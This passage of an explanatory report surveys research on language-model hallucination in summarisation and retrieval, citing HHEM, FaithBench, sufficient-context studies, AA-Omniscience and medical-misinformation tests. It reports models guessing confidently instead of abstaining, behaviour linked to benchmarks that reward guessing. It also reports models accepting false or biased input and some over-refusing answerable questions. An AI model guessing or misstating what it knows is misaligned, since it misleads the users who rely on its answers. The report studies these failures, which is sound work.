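| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.4% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.1% | 2.0% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
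| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.9% | 2.7% | 1.4% | 1.9% |

With language models as judges, R1's disadvantage shrinks from more than 10 percentage points to between 1 and 1.5, and o1 does better than GPT-4o rather than worse. General-purpose judges seem not to flag true additions. On the 50 hand-labelled R1 summaries, a language model with a simple prompt agreed with the human labels 14% of the time, while HHEM agreed 88%. On V3's summaries, which contained fewer such additions, the language model agreed 63% of the time and HHEM 70%.

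HHEM's strictness therefore probably accounts for most of R1's excess. Vectara has shown this only for the DeepSeek pair, and the high rates of GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro on the new articles could have another cause.

The strictness is reasonable because the instructions forbid outside knowledge. One article reported that police had found "plants" in an "elaborate grow house", and R1 wrote that it was a cannabis grow house. That was correct, but a reader would assume the article had said so. A model that fills gaps from parametric memory will also get some of them wrong, and a low temperature won't remove an addition like "South Korean" if it is the most probable continuation.

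### Human labels for harmless and harmful hallucinations

The category of harmless additions comes from *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a study by Vectara and several universities in which 11 people, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, labelled summaries by ten models. A hallucination is "benign" if world knowledge or common sense supports it and a reader would accept it. It is "unwanted" if it contradicts the passage, or is neither supported by it nor true. The label "questionable" covers cases on which people may reasonably differ.

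The table shows the share of each model's summaries that contain a hallucination, first counting only unwanted hallucinations and then all three kinds.

| Model | Unwanted only | With questionable | With questionable and benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3% | 52.5% | 65.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.3% | 54.1% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47.5% | 55.7% | 67.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.2% | 62.3% | 83.6% |
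| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.5% | 75.4% | 83.6% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5 7B have the same hallucination rate if every addition to the article counts, but Qwen made unwanted errors far more often. A firm that wants strict summaries would rate the two models equally, but one concerned only about false statements should prefer Claude.

The rates are high because Bao and colleagues chose passages on which automatic detectors disagreed. Some passages were also written to trick models, for example by mixing facts about two people in the same profession. With only about 60 summaries per model, small differences between models mean little.

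People also find these judgements hard. Bao and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. After the annotators had discussed their disagreements, alpha was 0.68 when they only had to separate unwanted hallucinations from the rest, and 0.58 when "questionable" was a separate category. When they worked alone, it was sometimes as low as 0.

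### How often detectors agree with people

On these difficult summaries, automatic detectors did little better than guessing. Bao and colleagues used balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on hallucinated summaries and its accuracy on the others. Guessing gives 50%, Vectara's commercial HHEM-2.1 reached 55.7%, and the best detector, GPT-4 Turbo, reached 57.7%. The way the passages were selected made the test hard, especially for the detectors whose disagreements had determined the selection, including the free version of HHEM.

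Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, tested detectors on FaithBench and three other sets of human-labelled summaries. The free version of HHEM averaged 65.8% when it judged whole summaries, and the best method, a prompt for GPT-4o, averaged 77.4%. Larger models tended to do better, but HHEM beat several models much larger than itself.

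Their own method, FaithJudge, shows a language model how people labelled other summaries of the same article before it judges a new one. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy on FaithBench rose to 84%. That figure covers only summaries that were faithful or had unwanted hallucinations. FaithJudge caught 322 of the 396 with unwanted hallucinations and wrongly flagged 27 of the 203 faithful ones. It was inconsistent on summaries with benign additions, flagging 34 of 84. It also needs human labels for every article, which would be expensive for 7,700 articles.

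Detector errors can change the order of models as well as their measured hallucination rates. Among the 45 possible pairs of ten models, Vectara's leaderboard put 16 in the opposite order from the human labels in FaithBench, and FaithJudge put six in the opposite order. In August 2025, for example, the leaderboard listed Qwen2.5 7B at 2.8% and Llama 3.1 70B at 5.0%, although people had found unwanted hallucinations much more often in Qwen's summaries. A 2024 edition had ranked Llama ahead. Some mismatch would occur even with a perfect detector, because the human labels cover only a small set of difficult passages.

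In August 2025, HHEM flagged only 0.6% of the leading model's easier summaries, so false alarms on those must be rare. That figure doesn't show how many errors HHEM misses, so the lowest rates could be too low. A gap like that between 3.3% and 13.6% on the new articles is too large to be sampling noise, but it may reflect both false statements and true additions, in unknown proportions.

Vectara has a commercial interest in these results. It ended its announcement of the new leaderboard by recommending its detector and a tool that corrects hallucinations. Its own language model, Mockingbird-2-Echo, came fifth in August 2025 with a hallucination rate of 0.9%, on a test that Vectara had designed and scored with its own detector. But Vectara's researchers co-wrote both studies that document HHEM's weaknesses, and they made the FaithBench labels public, so others can check detectors against them.

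## When the retrieved passages do not contain the answer

In Vectara's test, the model had the whole source in its prompt. A retrieval system may not give the model the answer, because the search returns the closest passages in the collection even when none of them contains it. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied how models handle passages that are relevant but incomplete. The strongest models of the time usually answered well when the passages were complete, but often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when the passages were incomplete.

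Roig's trap questions tested the same weakness with made-up documents and no search step, while Joren and colleagues used public question sets with real web pages and Wikipedia passages.

### What makes a context sufficient

They define a context as sufficient if a plausible answer to the question follows from it. A plausible answer is one of the right kind, such as a place for a question about a birthplace. The definition doesn't refer to the correct answer, so a program can apply it before anyone knows the correct answer. For the same reason, a passage with a false but plausible answer counts as sufficient.

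Under this definition, a passage is insufficient if it lacks any link needed to infer the answer. If the question is where Bob was born, a passage saying that his mother was born in New York is insufficient. It becomes sufficient if it adds that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. Similarly, "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't establish which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas, but adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the passage sufficient.

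The researchers labelled 115 pairs of questions and contexts by hand, and made many of them difficult by including text that named the right people or places without answering the question. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one example, matched 93% of these labels, compared with 81% for a simple check of whether the known answer appeared in the text. Gemini then labelled the questions in the main experiments, so a few of those labels will be wrong.

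| Question set | Questions | Documents supplied | Sufficient context |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA (facts that change over time) | 452 | Web pages chosen by hand | 77.4% |
| Musique (combining two to four facts) | 500 | 20 passages per question | 44.6% |
| HotPotQA (Wikipedia questions) | 500 | Top five search results | about 44% |

Joren and colleagues cut every context off at 6,000 tokens, and raising the limit to 10,000 made almost no difference to these shares. They didn't tune the search, so a better one would probably have found the answer more often on HotPotQA.

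### How a relevant passage invites a guess

Rashtchian and Juan (2025) give an example in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*. The question is which famous laboratory gave the "Page Not Found" error code its name, on the premise that the code is named after the laboratory's room 404, which once housed a central database of error messages. The retrieved passage explains that a 404 error means the server can't find a page, perhaps because of a typo or because someone has moved the page, but it doesn't mention a room or a laboratory.

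The question already mentions the room, the database and a famous laboratory, so only the laboratory's name is missing. The passage is about the web, which makes laboratories associated with the web more probable. Suppose the model's probabilities are 0.40 for CERN, where the web was invented, 0.20 for Bell Labs, 0.10 for MIT and 0.30 for "I don't know". Greedy decoding then gives CERN every time, although the passage does not support that answer.

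A grader would mark this guess as correct because CERN is the expected answer. (The story about the room is a popular myth, so a passage that did name CERN would be a sufficient but false context.) The same steps lead to a wrong answer when the model has not learned the missing fact.

Suppose an employee asks the handbook assistant how many weeks' notice to give before parental leave, and the retrieved passage gives only the maximum length of the leave, 16 weeks. The model could answer "four weeks", which is common in other firms' handbooks, or give 16 weeks as the notice period. Either answer would link to a real page about parental leave, and a reader who glanced at the page might not see that it doesn't give the notice period.

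### How often the models were right, wrong or abstained

Joren and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's smaller Gemma 2 27B. A language model compared each response with a reference answer and labelled it correct, an abstention or a hallucination, meaning a wrong answer. The study therefore measured factual accuracy, and a right answer from parametric memory counted as correct even if the passages didn't support it.

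In their talk *Sufficient Context*, Rashtchian, Joren and colleagues (2025) reported that sufficient context raised the share of correct answers by 20% to 40%. When the models failed despite having sufficient context, they usually gave a wrong answer rather than abstaining. Some of these failures came from questions that required combining facts or doing arithmetic, and in others the reference answer disagreed with the source.

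When the context was insufficient, the leading models still answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time. Some of these answers were lucky guesses, as on yes-or-no questions, where a guess has an even chance of being right. In other cases, the model filled in what was missing from a partial answer in the passages. One question was about the role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* had played in a television series. The context listed the film's actresses but not their television roles, so the role had to come from the model's training. The researchers think that most of the correct answers came from such parametric memory, the information a model stores during training.

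Adding documents made the three leading models abstain less often:

| Model | Abstained without documents | Abstained with documents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Joren and colleagues suggest that any context at all may make a model more confident. But the right-hand column includes questions with sufficient context, which a model should answer. They don't say which question set these figures come from, though Gemini's 100% matches its result on FreshQA. If the figures are all from FreshQA, a model that abstained on exactly the questions with insufficient context would have abstained 22.6% of the time. Claude's abstention rate was more than twice that, and Gemini's was slightly below it.

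The instructions may also have contributed. The main prompts told the models to use only the search results but didn't offer "I don't know" as a possible reply. One told the model to give only the answer.

Gemma answered wrongly on 10.2% of questions without any context and on 66.1% with insufficient context. Rashtchian and Juan present this as evidence that context leads to more hallucination, but the two figures cover different sets of questions. The first covers all the questions, while the second covers only those for which the passages fell short, and these may well be harder. A fair test would use the same questions with and without the insufficient passages. The figures do show that Gemma usually failed to abstain when it should have, but not how many of its wrong answers the passages caused.

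A second experiment in the paper, with two smaller models, is better controlled in one respect because the prompts invited the models to say "I don't know" both with and without documents. Each table cell gives the share of responses without documents, then with them.

| Model and question set | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Musique | 2.8% → 19.6% | 76.4% → 53.6% | 20.8% → 26.8% |
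| Llama 3.1 8B, HotPotQA | 18.8% → 36.8% | 57.0% → 40.4% | 24.2% → 22.8% |
| Mistral 7B, Musique | 6.6% → 28.8% | 29.8% → 11.8% | 63.6% → 59.4% |
| Mistral 7B, HotPotQA | 32.0% → 46.6% | 7.6% → 9.2% | 60.4% → 44.2% |

Adding retrieved documents increased the share of correct answers in all four cases and the share of wrong answers in only one. These figures combine sufficient and insufficient contexts, so they could obscure a harmful effect of the insufficient ones. Still, they don't support a general claim that retrieval makes models answer wrongly more often.

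### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Kalai and colleagues attribute hallucination partly to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that it has rarely seen. The researchers show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage.

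That doesn't explain why models still guess after later training, which is partly meant to reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam among the tests scored this way.

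Suppose a guess has probability p of being right and a wrong answer costs c points. The expected score for guessing is

p - c(1 - p)

and the score for abstaining is 0. Without a penalty, c is 0 and the expected score is p, so guessing pays whenever there is any chance at all of being right. With a penalty, it pays only if p is greater than c/(1 + c).

| Chance that the guess is right | No penalty | Lose 1 point if wrong | Lose 3 points if wrong |
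|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | -0.80 | -2.60 |
| 25% | 0.25 | -0.50 | -2.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | -0.60 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Suppose a correct answer earns one point and declining to answer earns zero. If a wrong answer loses one point, a model should guess only when it is more than 50% sure of its answer. If a wrong answer loses three points, that threshold rises to 75%.

The scoring can also reverse the ranking of two models. For example, suppose two models can each answer 60 of the 100 questions on a test. The first abstains on the other 40, while the second guesses and gets ten of them right. Without a penalty for wrong answers, the second model leads by 70 to 60, so a developer comparing accuracy alone would choose the model that invents answers. If each wrong answer loses a point, the second model's 30 errors reduce its score to 40, and the first model ranks higher.

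Kalai and colleagues want to change how existing tests are scored, because they doubt that a few extra hallucination tests can outweigh all those that reward guessing. In a talk on the work, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala (2025) proposed one point for a correct answer, zero for admitting uncertainty and a negative score for an error.

The same calculation applies to a model with documents. A relevant passage that lacks the answer may narrow down the candidates, which slightly raises p, the chance that a guess is correct. Under accuracy scoring, even a small p makes guessing score better on average than abstaining. This shows which behaviour the tests reward, but not how much of the guessing in real models comes from developers training towards those tests.

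Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), who built HalluHard, cite a finding that reinforcement fine-tuning, which trains a model by rewarding its better answers, can make it less likely to refuse unanswerable questions. Joren and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to train models to abstain. They trained Llama and Mistral on 2,000 examples with documents, replacing the answers in a fifth of them with "I don't know". On Musique, Llama's abstention rate fell from 53.6% before this training to between 37% and 39%, and Mistral's fell from 11.8% to about 2% or less.

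Training only on examples with real answers reduced abstention even further, so the "I don't know" examples had some effect. The researchers may have weakened that effect by how they chose the final models. They saved several versions during training and kept the one with the most correct answers, without giving any credit for abstaining.

### Guessing without documents in late 2026

Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing firm, measures guessing with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. The test supplies no documents, so it shows how models behave when parametric memory fails, not when retrieval does. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those on which it abstained.

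| Model | Effort setting | Guessed when it did not know |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

The figure for OpenAI's Astra comes from *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026), and the others come from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026). The spread suggests that capable models don't have to guess often, although the test doesn't show what Google did differently.

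These rates don't account for how often a model answers correctly. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* reports an accuracy of 66% for Opus 5.5 at a slightly lower effort setting. If its accuracy is about the same at maximum effort, a 50% hallucination rate means it answers about 17% of all the questions incorrectly. A year earlier, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) reported an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81% for GPT-5 at high effort, so it answered about half of the questions incorrectly.

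AA-Omniscience also has an overall index that penalises wrong answers, much as Kalai and colleagues recommend. Only three leading models scored above zero when the test launched in November 2025, but Gemini 4 Carbon has since reached 54.

### Near misses and unrelated passages

A model that rarely guesses from memory may still answer when it has a relevant but incomplete passage. In the closest 2026 test of this, *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao gave 12 open-weight models 300 questions with sufficient passages and 300 with insufficient ones, and told them to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer.

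In one example of a near miss, the question asks when the director of the film *Parasite* was born. One passage names the director, Bong Joon-ho, and another mentions that the film won an award in 2019, but neither gives his year of birth.

| Model | Answered with insufficient passages | Refused with sufficient passages |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 40.0% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 40.7% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 48.7% | 11.7% |
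| Qwen3 0.6B | 53.7% | 29.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.0% | 7.7% |
| Zephyr 7B | 82.7% | 3.0% |
| SmolLM2 135M | 99.3% | 0.3% |

The models apparently used greedy decoding, so this test combined supplied documents, an instruction to abstain and a temperature of zero. Even so, the most cautious model answered 40% of the questions that it should have refused. That figure includes both right and wrong answers, so the model may have answered some of the questions correctly from memory.

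Qwen3 0.6B refused nearly half of the questions with insufficient passages, but it also refused 30% of those with sufficient ones. This suggests a general tendency to refuse more than an ability to notice missing information. All 12 models are small or medium-sized, with at most 32 billion parameters, so the leading proprietary models of 2026 may do considerably better.

Models abstain much more readily when the passages are plainly about something else. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) describes a model that was given true but off-topic passages and told to answer only from the context. It abstained in all 147 runs, including on questions it could answer without documents. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) reports a 95% refusal rate on legal questions when the passages were chosen at random, and the rate varied sharply with the search method used to select passages.

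Abstention lowers accuracy here too. The model in *In RAG We Trust?* was about six percentage points more accurate with no context than with ordinary retrieved passages. It named the San Francisco 49ers from memory when asked which team Kaepernick played for, but replied "Not enough information" when the search had missed the relevant passage. That reply is correct for a firm that wants answers only from its own documents.

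A firm that tests its assistant with unrelated passages will overestimate how often it abstains, because unrelated passages can be easy to spot. Chen and colleagues found that, on one question set, counting how many of the question's words appeared in the passage separated answerable questions from unrelated ones almost perfectly, with a score of 0.993 where 0.5 is chance. The score fell to 0.573 when people had written the unanswerable questions to fit the passage.

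### Deciding when to answer

The simplest remedy is to check the passages first and abstain whenever they are insufficient. Joren and colleagues rejected this because it loses the correct answers that models give with insufficient context. On HotPotQA, about 56 of every 100 questions had insufficient context, and the leading models answered at least 35% of those correctly, so abstaining would lose about 20 correct answers per 100 questions. A firm that forbids unsupported answers might accept that loss.

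The researchers instead combined the sufficiency check with the model's confidence. For Gemini and GPT, they asked the model for its two most likely answers and a probability for each. For Gemma, they drew 20 answers and repeatedly asked the model whether those answers were correct.

A smaller Google model, FLAMe, classified the passages as sufficient or insufficient. It processed the context in chunks of 1,600 tokens and labelled the whole context sufficient if any one chunk was, so it could miss an answer spread over two chunks. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, then combined FLAMe's label with the confidence figure to estimate the risk of a wrong answer. The system abstains if the estimated risk is above a threshold, which the firm can set.

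A stricter threshold leaves more questions unanswered but makes the remaining answers more reliable. When Gemini answered about 70% of the HotPotQA questions (a share the study calls coverage), adding the sufficiency check raised accuracy on those answers by more than five percentage points over using confidence alone. That is about four fewer wrong answers per 100 questions asked, with about 30 left unanswered.

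Adding the sufficiency check improved results by between 2% and 10% overall across Gemini, GPT and Gemma. For Gemma on HotPotQA, the gain exceeded ten points, but only at the strictest thresholds, where the model answers the fewest questions. On Musique, where Gemma was right on just 18.4% of questions, the check added nothing, and the fitted statistical model gave it no weight.

The method also adds computation to every question, since FLAMe has 24 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues built RINSE, a check that needs much less computation. It takes 36.5 milliseconds and runs before the model writes anything. It scores whether the passages cover each part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and whether a small language model rates the passages as sufficient together. Given a sufficient and an insufficient version of the same case, RINSE ranked the sufficient one higher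 83.7% of the time on average, compared with 78.4% for a leading proprietary model prompted directly.

Their results also suggest that confidence is a poor guide when the documents contain facts the model could not have learned in training. On questions about fabricated news stories, four methods that relied on a generated answer ranked the sufficient passages higher only 50% to 52% of the time, which is close to chance, compared with 77% for RINSE. A firm's internal policies are more like those news stories than like Wikipedia, so a handbook assistant would probably gain more from checking the passages than from relying on the model's confidence.

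## When the supplied text is false or contradicts what the model learned

A check for sufficient context does not screen out false passages, and the model may not recognize them as false either. In a 2025 experiment, six language models treated an invented medical detail as real in about half to more than four fifths of cases, depending on the model, and lowering the temperature made no real difference.

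### Invented details in patient cases

Mahmud Omar and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai published the experiment in *Communications Medicine*. They gave the models 300 patient descriptions designed by physicians, each containing one made-up disease, symptom or test. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* (2025) gives examples, including a laboratory test called "serum neurostatin" and a disease called "Casper-Lew Syndrome". One chatbot described the syndrome as a rare neurological condition with fever, neck stiffness and headaches.

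The researchers counted a response as a hallucination if it treated the invented detail as valid. A response passed if it expressed doubt or left the detail out, so a model could pass without detecting anything wrong. This is a test of factual accuracy. A response that repeated the detail could fail while remaining faithful to the supplied text, though adding symptoms that the text didn't mention would make it unfaithful too.

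Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025) gives an average hallucination rate of 66% without safeguards. The worst model, a small version of DeepSeek, reached 82.7%. A one-line caution in the prompt reduced the average to 44%, and GPT-4o's rate fell from 53% to 23%. Setting the temperature to zero had no real effect.

Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* explains that the caution reminded the model that the information might be inaccurate. It also told the model to use only clinically validated information and to admit uncertainty. Unlike a lower temperature, these words can change which continuation is most probable.

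A follow-up, *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025), found that GPT-5 accepted or elaborated on the invented detail in 65% of runs, more often than GPT-4o. With a cautionary prompt, the rate dropped to 7.67%. GPT-5 must therefore have learned enough to tell most of the invented terms from real ones, but its answers didn't reflect this by default.

Every case in these tests contained an invented detail, so a prompt that made a model doubt everything would have scored perfectly. The results don't show how often the cautionary prompt would make a model question a real but rare disease.

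The same group later tested a use closer to that of a document assistant. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes the study, which appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026 and used more than a million prompts and nine models. In one part, the researchers added a single false recommendation to real hospital discharge notes. One note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models repeated this as ordinary medical guidance. Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, concluded that a claim's wording influences these models more than its correctness does.

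### Patients who insist on a wrong diagnosis

A model has some chance of spotting an invented disease because nothing in its training data supports it, but a real disease that the patient doesn't have is harder to reject. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) tested this with 1,273 multiple-choice cases in the style of the US medical licensing examination.

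GPT-4o mini played the patient. In the standard version, the patient described the case fully and neutrally. In the biased version, the patient had settled on one of the wrong answers, stressed the symptoms that fitted it, and played down the others without omitting them. After three rounds of conversation, the model under test had to choose one of four answers.

| Model | Accuracy, standard patient | Accuracy, biased patient |
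|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.5% | 47.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% |

These results are for T = 1. If the models had picked at random among the three wrong answers, a third of their errors would have matched the one the patient preferred. The actual share ranged from 46.7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 81.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the patient's statements made the models more likely to choose that wrong answer over the others.

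Zuo and colleagues repeated the consultations at temperatures of 0.7, 0.3 and 0. With the standard patient, lowering the temperature raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 3.2 percentage points and Gemini 1.5 Pro's by 4.7. With the biased patient, it gave the stronger models no consistent benefit and made two weaker ones less accurate. Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B lost 13.3 points and GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 2.8, leaving both at about 22%, below the 25% expected from random guessing.

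The two-answer arithmetic predicts this, because a biased patient makes a wrong answer the most probable one on more questions. Zuo and colleagues offer a similar explanation and add that greedy decoding may commit the model to the patient's view early in the conversation.

Warnings worked less well here than in the experiment with invented terms. Telling the models to look out for the patient's bias raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy by 7.8 points but lowered that of Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o mini by 2.5 points each. Telling them to separate objective from subjective information lowered accuracy in four of the six models. Only the instruction to consider all relevant medical aspects helped every model, by at most 5.5 points. Zuo and colleagues think the bias is hard to isolate because it is mixed with plausible descriptions of symptoms.

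Having a second model, OpenAI's o1-mini, read the finished conversation and make the diagnosis worked better. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy with biased patients rose from 25.0% to 63.7%. Part of this gain comes from o1-mini being better at medicine, since it also raised accuracy with standard patients from 64.0% to 78.5%. The pair was still about 15 points less accurate with biased patients than with standard ones, compared with a gap of 39 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo alone. For GPT-4o, adding the second model widened the gap from 8.5 points to 12.4.

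The simulated patients were more stubborn than most real ones, and all six models date from 2024 or earlier. The models also had no option to abstain, which a cautious model might have used.

### When a document overrides parametric memory

To measure how often a document overrides what a model learned in training, researchers first need to know how the model answers without the document. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) asked six models that were leading or widely used at the time 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. The models answered first with no document and then with one that contained the answer, which the researchers had altered in some versions.

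| Model | Adopted a wrong document when memory was right | Adopted a right document when memory was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 84.1% |

When given a false document, GPT-4o gave up a correct answer for a false one in three cases out of five. Claude Opus did so about half as often, yet it accepted correct documents at practically the same rate. A model can therefore resist some false text without ignoring good text. With a correct document, both models answered about 94% of the questions correctly, up from about 46% without one, so their accuracy on answerable questions would not have revealed the difference in how often they accepted false text.

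The size of the alteration strongly affected whether GPT-4o followed the document. For the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, the original document gave 30 mg, while GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document. It adopted an altered figure of 45 mg but rejected 3 mg and 300 mg, answering 20 mg again. When the researchers changed a person's birthplace from Simferopol to Sevastopol, another real city, GPT-4o followed the document. When they changed it to "Simpsonsopolis", the model answered Simferopol, though its answer without a document had been Kharkiv. Absurd errors are thus the least dangerous kind, since the model tends to repeat the small ones that an editor might overlook.

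Models also followed the document less often when they were more confident in their own answer, which Wu and colleagues measured by the probability of the answer's tokens without the document. For every ten-point rise in that probability, the rate of following the document fell by between 1 and 4.5 points, depending on the subject and model. Because this effect is modest, even high confidence in a correct answer gave limited protection against false documents.

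GPT-4 also followed the document less often when the prompt was looser. The strict prompt told it to keep to the context and not to rely on previous knowledge, much like the instruction in a handbook assistant. The loose prompt told it to consider the context but use reasonable judgement. With the loose prompt, the rate at which it followed the document also fell more steeply as its confidence in its own answer rose.

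Adding four more documents to each question reduced the share of wrong answers that GPT-4o adopted from 58.2% to 38.3%. But when the original document was correct, the additional documents lowered Claude Opus's accuracy from 93.9% to 84.3%.

Wu and colleagues filled the test with errors, so these figures show what happens when a document is wrong, not how often a firm's documents are wrong. They also chose simple factual questions, and a false premise in a longer argument might be harder to detect.

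### More convincing text and newer models

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two earlier studies that reached very different conclusions about whether models follow the supplied text or what they learned in training. In a 2021 study, researchers swapped one name in a passage for another, and models still gave the answer they had learned 47% of the time. In a later study, researchers supplied fluently written false evidence, and models followed it 96% of the time.

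The quality of the false text explains much of the gap between the studies. A swapped name can clash with the rest of its passage, which is not a problem when the whole passage is written to support the false answer. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) also attributes the earlier finding, that models kept to their learned answers, to crude substitutions. The studies used different generations of models too, which probably contributed. An outdated handbook is closer to a passage written to support a false answer, because every sentence in it was once true and fits the others.

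Contradictory text can mislead newer models too. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites a test in which GPT-5.2 answered 89.2% of questions correctly on tasks that called for its own knowledge. Its accuracy fell to 33.7% when highly plausible text contradicted that knowledge. Following the text was wrong on these tasks, although it would have been right for a handbook assistant told to use only the supplied passages.

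*Task Matters* (2025) makes this dependence on the task its main point. It warns that blindly following the context could be especially harmful when a language model grades other models' answers, because a false reference text would distort the grades.

Models can also hold on to outdated knowledge. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that supplied text changes models' answers least on facts that change over time or that people dispute. Whether a fact was changeable or disputed predicted resistance to the text better than how well known the fact was. This is a problem for retrieval, because facts that change are a main reason for supplying documents.

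Supplied passages can also contradict one another, for instance when a firm's index holds two editions of the same policy. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, tested seven models on such conflicts and found that they consistently favored whichever evidence came earlier in the context. The order in which passages are ranked could therefore determine which edition an employee hears about. The researchers also found internal signs that the models had detected the conflict, even though they often failed to resolve it.

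### Copying from the context and adding stored knowledge

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, examined the inner workings of models to find out why they sometimes depart from a correct passage in their context. They studied only cases where the retrieved text was accurate and relevant, and counted a response as a hallucination if it contradicted the text or went beyond it.

A language model processes each token through a stack of layers. Along the way it keeps a running list of numbers for that token, called the residual stream, and the last layer turns this list into scores for the next token. Each layer adds to the list in two ways:

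- Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, including those of the documents. Some of them, called copying heads, mainly pass on the tokens they focus on.
- Feed-forward networks add information stored in the parameters. Sun and colleagues call those in the later layers that are most strongly linked to hallucination "knowledge" networks.

They measured both contributions for every token the model wrote. For the context, they took the tenth of the context tokens that an attention head focused on most, and computed how similar the model's internal representation of these tokens was to that of the new token. For stored knowledge, they converted the residual stream into next-token probabilities just before and just after a feed-forward network. A large change meant that the network had added a lot of stored knowledge.

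They then compared supported and hallucinated responses from Llama 2 7B, a small 2023 model, using human labels. Of the model's 1,024 attention heads, 1,006 had higher context scores on average in the supported responses. In the later layers, the feed-forward networks changed the probabilities more in the hallucinated responses. The heads most closely linked to hallucination tended to be copying heads, with correlations of 0.41 and 0.46 on two measures of that link.

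Hard questions could produce the correlations by disturbing everything at once, so the researchers also intervened. They added noise to the copying heads' attention and amplified the knowledge networks, then did the same to other heads and networks for comparison. Disturbing the suspected components made the model significantly worse at predicting the text of supported responses. This shows that the components matter for writing such text, although it is less direct evidence than switching a hallucination on and off would be.

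The model sometimes failed to find the right passage, but more often its copying heads focused on the right tokens and it lost the information later, while writing. Retrieving better passages would not fix that loss.

Sun and colleagues combined the two measures into a hallucination score for each token:

H = sum of (alpha × P) over the knowledge networks - sum of (beta × E) over the copying heads

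where P is the amount of stored knowledge added, E is the context score, and alpha and beta are positive weights fitted to data. On Llama 2 7B, a version that scores chunks of text instead of single tokens reached 0.746 at telling hallucinated from supported responses, where 0.5 is chance. The best of the other methods reached 0.729. On a second set of questions the lead was larger, at 0.795 against 0.711.

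When a token's score passes a threshold, the software can also strengthen the copying heads and weaken the knowledge networks for that token. GPT-4o rated the resulting answers somewhat more truthful.

All of these tests used Llama models with at most 13 billion parameters, and the heads' roles may be less distinct than they appear. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes later work in which heads that favour the context and heads that favour memory could switch roles when the degree of conflict changed slightly. Adjusting a fixed set of heads may therefore not reliably shift a model towards the context or towards memory.

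### Context-aware decoding

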